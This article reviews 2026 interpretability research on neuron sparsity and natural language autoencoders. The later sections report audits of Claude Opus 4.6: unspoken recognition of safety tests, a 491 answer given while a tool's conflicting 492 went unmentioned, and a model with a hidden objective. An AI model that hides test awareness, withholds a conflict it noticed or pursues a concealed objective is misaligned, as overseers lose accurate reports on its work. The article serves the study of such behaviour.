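Some practical results still support the neuron approach. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained with labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original also helped an auditor find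 hidden behaviours. On these tasks, neurons thus have much the same advantages and disadvantages as latents, but do not require training a dictionary.

### Sparse activity without arbitrary packing

The neuron studies still rely on sparse activity. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, and the language model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later computation came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. These researchers dispute that models pack unrelated concepts together, but they don't dispute that only a small share of a model's units matters at any moment.

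Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents for tracing circuits, the sets of units that together produce a particular output. They used the activations inside the MLP. The MLP's output is harder to interpret one coordinate at a time, because it spreads each neuron's contribution over the whole residual stream.

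Sparsity looks less impressive in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models each needed per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. All four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, showed the same pattern. The largest Gemma model needed an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers. The autoencoders in earlier studies typically used a few dozen to a few hundred latents per hidden state, although their reconstructions may have harmed the model more.

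The result differs from Goodfire's partly because Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted this shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all neurons were ranked together. The router can also make expert neurons look selective by sending them similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting tokens with a standard clustering algorithm had nearly the same effect. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

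### Why readable neurons leave the residual stream unexplained

Even if neurons are readable, a defender of sparse autoencoders can argue that hidden states still need a dictionary. Unlike the neurons, the residual stream has no preferred axes, as Elhage and colleagues also point out. Rotating every hidden state and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would change the coordinates without changing the model's outputs. Reading the residual stream one coordinate at a time therefore can't reveal its concepts.

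Neurons do provide a partial decomposition of the residual stream. At any point, the stream is the sum of the token's embedding, the outputs of the attention layers (which move information between tokens) and the contributions $a\,w$ of all earlier neurons. The neuron terms are exact, but they leave out what attention and the embedding add. They also show how the hidden state was built rather than what it now represents. If one neuron adds a direction and a later one cancels it, both terms appear in the decomposition even though the direction is gone.

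Clean neurons are also compatible with superposition in the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to hidden states of 5,376 dimensions. If they write more than 5,376 independent concepts, some of the directions must overlap, and the storage argument for sparsity applies again. The neuron studies have weakened the evidence for superposition from polysemantic neurons, but they have not shown that the residual stream is free of it.

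### Training a model to describe a hidden state

Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the description, without seeing the original text, and computes a vector. Training minimises the average of

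$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. If the description lets the reconstructor rebuild the hidden state accurately, it must carry much of the same information.

Training from scratch gave nonsensical descriptions, so the team began with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and wrote summaries of what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the model's hidden states, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden states from the summaries. This stage used summaries of text, not labels for concepts. It reached an explained variance of about 30–40%.

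Reinforcement learning then improved the descriptions. Words are discrete, so gradient descent cannot pass the reconstruction error back through them as it does through a sparse autoencoder's latents. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state. If three of them have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the hidden state from the verbalizer's descriptions. Explained variance rose to 60–80%.

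Another term in the training objective keeps the verbalizer's wording close to the style it had after the supervised stage. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), this discourages descriptions that the reconstructor can use but people cannot understand.

The method assumes neither sparsity nor linearity. A description can express how concepts relate, for example that the user writes in English but is probably a native Russian speaker, whereas a list of active latents would show only "English" and "Russian". The reconstructor is a whole language model, so it can combine the words nonlinearly. The length limit still requires the description to be compact, but it doesn't have to be built from a few fixed directions.

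### Whether the descriptions carry real information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew what information the hidden state should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these scores are useful mainly for comparing one natural language autoencoder with another.

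The usual objection to written descriptions is that the verbalizer may recover the text and comment on it instead of describing anything the model has inferred. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Verbalizers trained on the original models named the word at 14–27% of positions in the retrained ones. They could not have copied the word from the text, although they might have guessed it from the hints. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a stricter kind of test. One of its tasks is to identify the native language of the writer of an English essay. To check that the knowledge is hidden, the study also asks Qwen3-8B the question directly in 32 wordings.

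Experiments on the model's output give more direct evidence. Before Opus 4.6 began the second line of a couplet that usually ends in "rabbit", the description of its hidden state already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the hidden state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

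In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change to the hidden state did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it did more than promote the words the researchers had put in. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

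### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. This led the team to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data, and this independent confirmation makes the result strong.

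In the audit, the team also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing such signs if any of the tokens' descriptions mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these signs in 16% of responses to a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% for ordinary use of claude.ai.

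Nobody can check these figures against what the model represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect those representations. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the measure, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. These results support comparisons between conditions, but not the percentages themselves. With 50 tokens per response, a false alarm rate of one token in a thousand would mark about 5% of responses as aware.

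The team also compared the method directly with sparse autoencoders. They gave AI agents different tools to investigate the hidden-objective model that Marks and colleagues had built for their auditing game. Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the cause in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had a sparse autoencoder.

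Both autoencoders trained only on general text, so the dictionary had little chance to learn a latent for the hidden objective. The natural language autoencoder had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model, which already contained some of the relevant knowledge. Its success also depended on the layer, since a version trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the objective behind them.

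### Fluent but false descriptions

Descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Readers cannot check claims about the model's reasoning against the passage, as they can with claims about the text.

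A description can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate. If the verbalizer wrote about dogs whenever the hidden state concerned baking, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" means baking and rebuild the hidden state perfectly. Something similar happened in an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that began with deliberately wrong summaries. Reconstruction was nearly as accurate as with the normal start, although 99.3% of the statements were implausible. Even with the normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Qwen2.5-7B is much smaller than Opus 4.6, but these results suggest that descriptions stay truthful mainly because of the supervised stage, not the reconstruction error.

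Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their descriptions contained a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so the information was mostly in the meaning rather than the exact wording. But a reconstructor that had learned to read "dogs" as baking would still do so after a translation into French, so these tests cannot rule out false statements. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

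Latents are less prone to this kind of error, because each is a simple function of the hidden state and cannot add plausible but invented details. They also take much less compute. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens per hidden state, which makes it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic's audit used the two methods together. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The written descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The team then traced the influence of individual latents and found that one for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was processing the question.
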